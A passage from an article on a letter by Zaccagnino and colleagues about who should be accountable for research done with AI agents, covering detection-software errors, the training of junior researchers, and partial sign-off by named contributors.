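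One of their examples is software that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings. Researchers who assume the software works can miss both its false detections and the real arrivals it overlooked. To find the overlooked arrivals, somebody has to inspect recordings in which the software found nothing. A log of detections wouldn't prompt anyone to do this, but a seismologist who expects to defend the results might think of it. Mistakes in this field can also affect how governments prepare for disasters, so the public has a strong interest in knowing who is accountable for an estimate.

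According to the letter, scientists learn to judge results by doing research, making mistakes and explaining themselves to colleagues. If institutions use agents to replace the work of junior researchers, there may be fewer people in 20 years who can read a formal statement, audit an analysis or tell a real defect from a false alarm. All the alternatives to individual sign-off depend on such people. Zaccagnino and colleagues therefore want oral discussion to play a larger part in degrees and appointments, similar to STOC's video rule, and they want institutions to give reviewers time and recognition for their work.

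They also accept that technical tools have limits. They recommend using ORCIDs to confirm who contributed, but note that an identifier doesn't establish scientific validity. They also hold that being able to reproduce a calculation doesn't show that its assumptions are right. *AI and Mathematical Research*, by the German mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), takes a similar position. One of its principles is that requirements for correctness apply whatever tool a researcher uses, and another is that "Not everything may be delegated".

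The letter offers no evidence that papers with a responsible human author are more accurate, and the medical experiments suggest that a person who merely approves AI output will miss many errors. Zaccagnino and colleagues could reply that they ask for more than approval, since they want authors to understand and verify what they sign and institutions to give them time to do so. That reply works well for scientists with the relevant expertise, but less well for those who used an agent because they lacked it.

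A named person could also sign for part of a paper instead of the whole. For a Lean-checked theorem, a mathematician could declare that the formal statement matched the one in the abstract. For the enzyme study, a technician could confirm that the 40 discarded readings came from a faulty instrument, and a statistician could confirm that the record included every analysis the agent tried. Each would vouch for something they had been able to check, and a critic would know whom to ask about it. Someone would still need to answer for the paper's overall conclusion, and in a laboratory with one scientist and many agents, that person would be the scientist.
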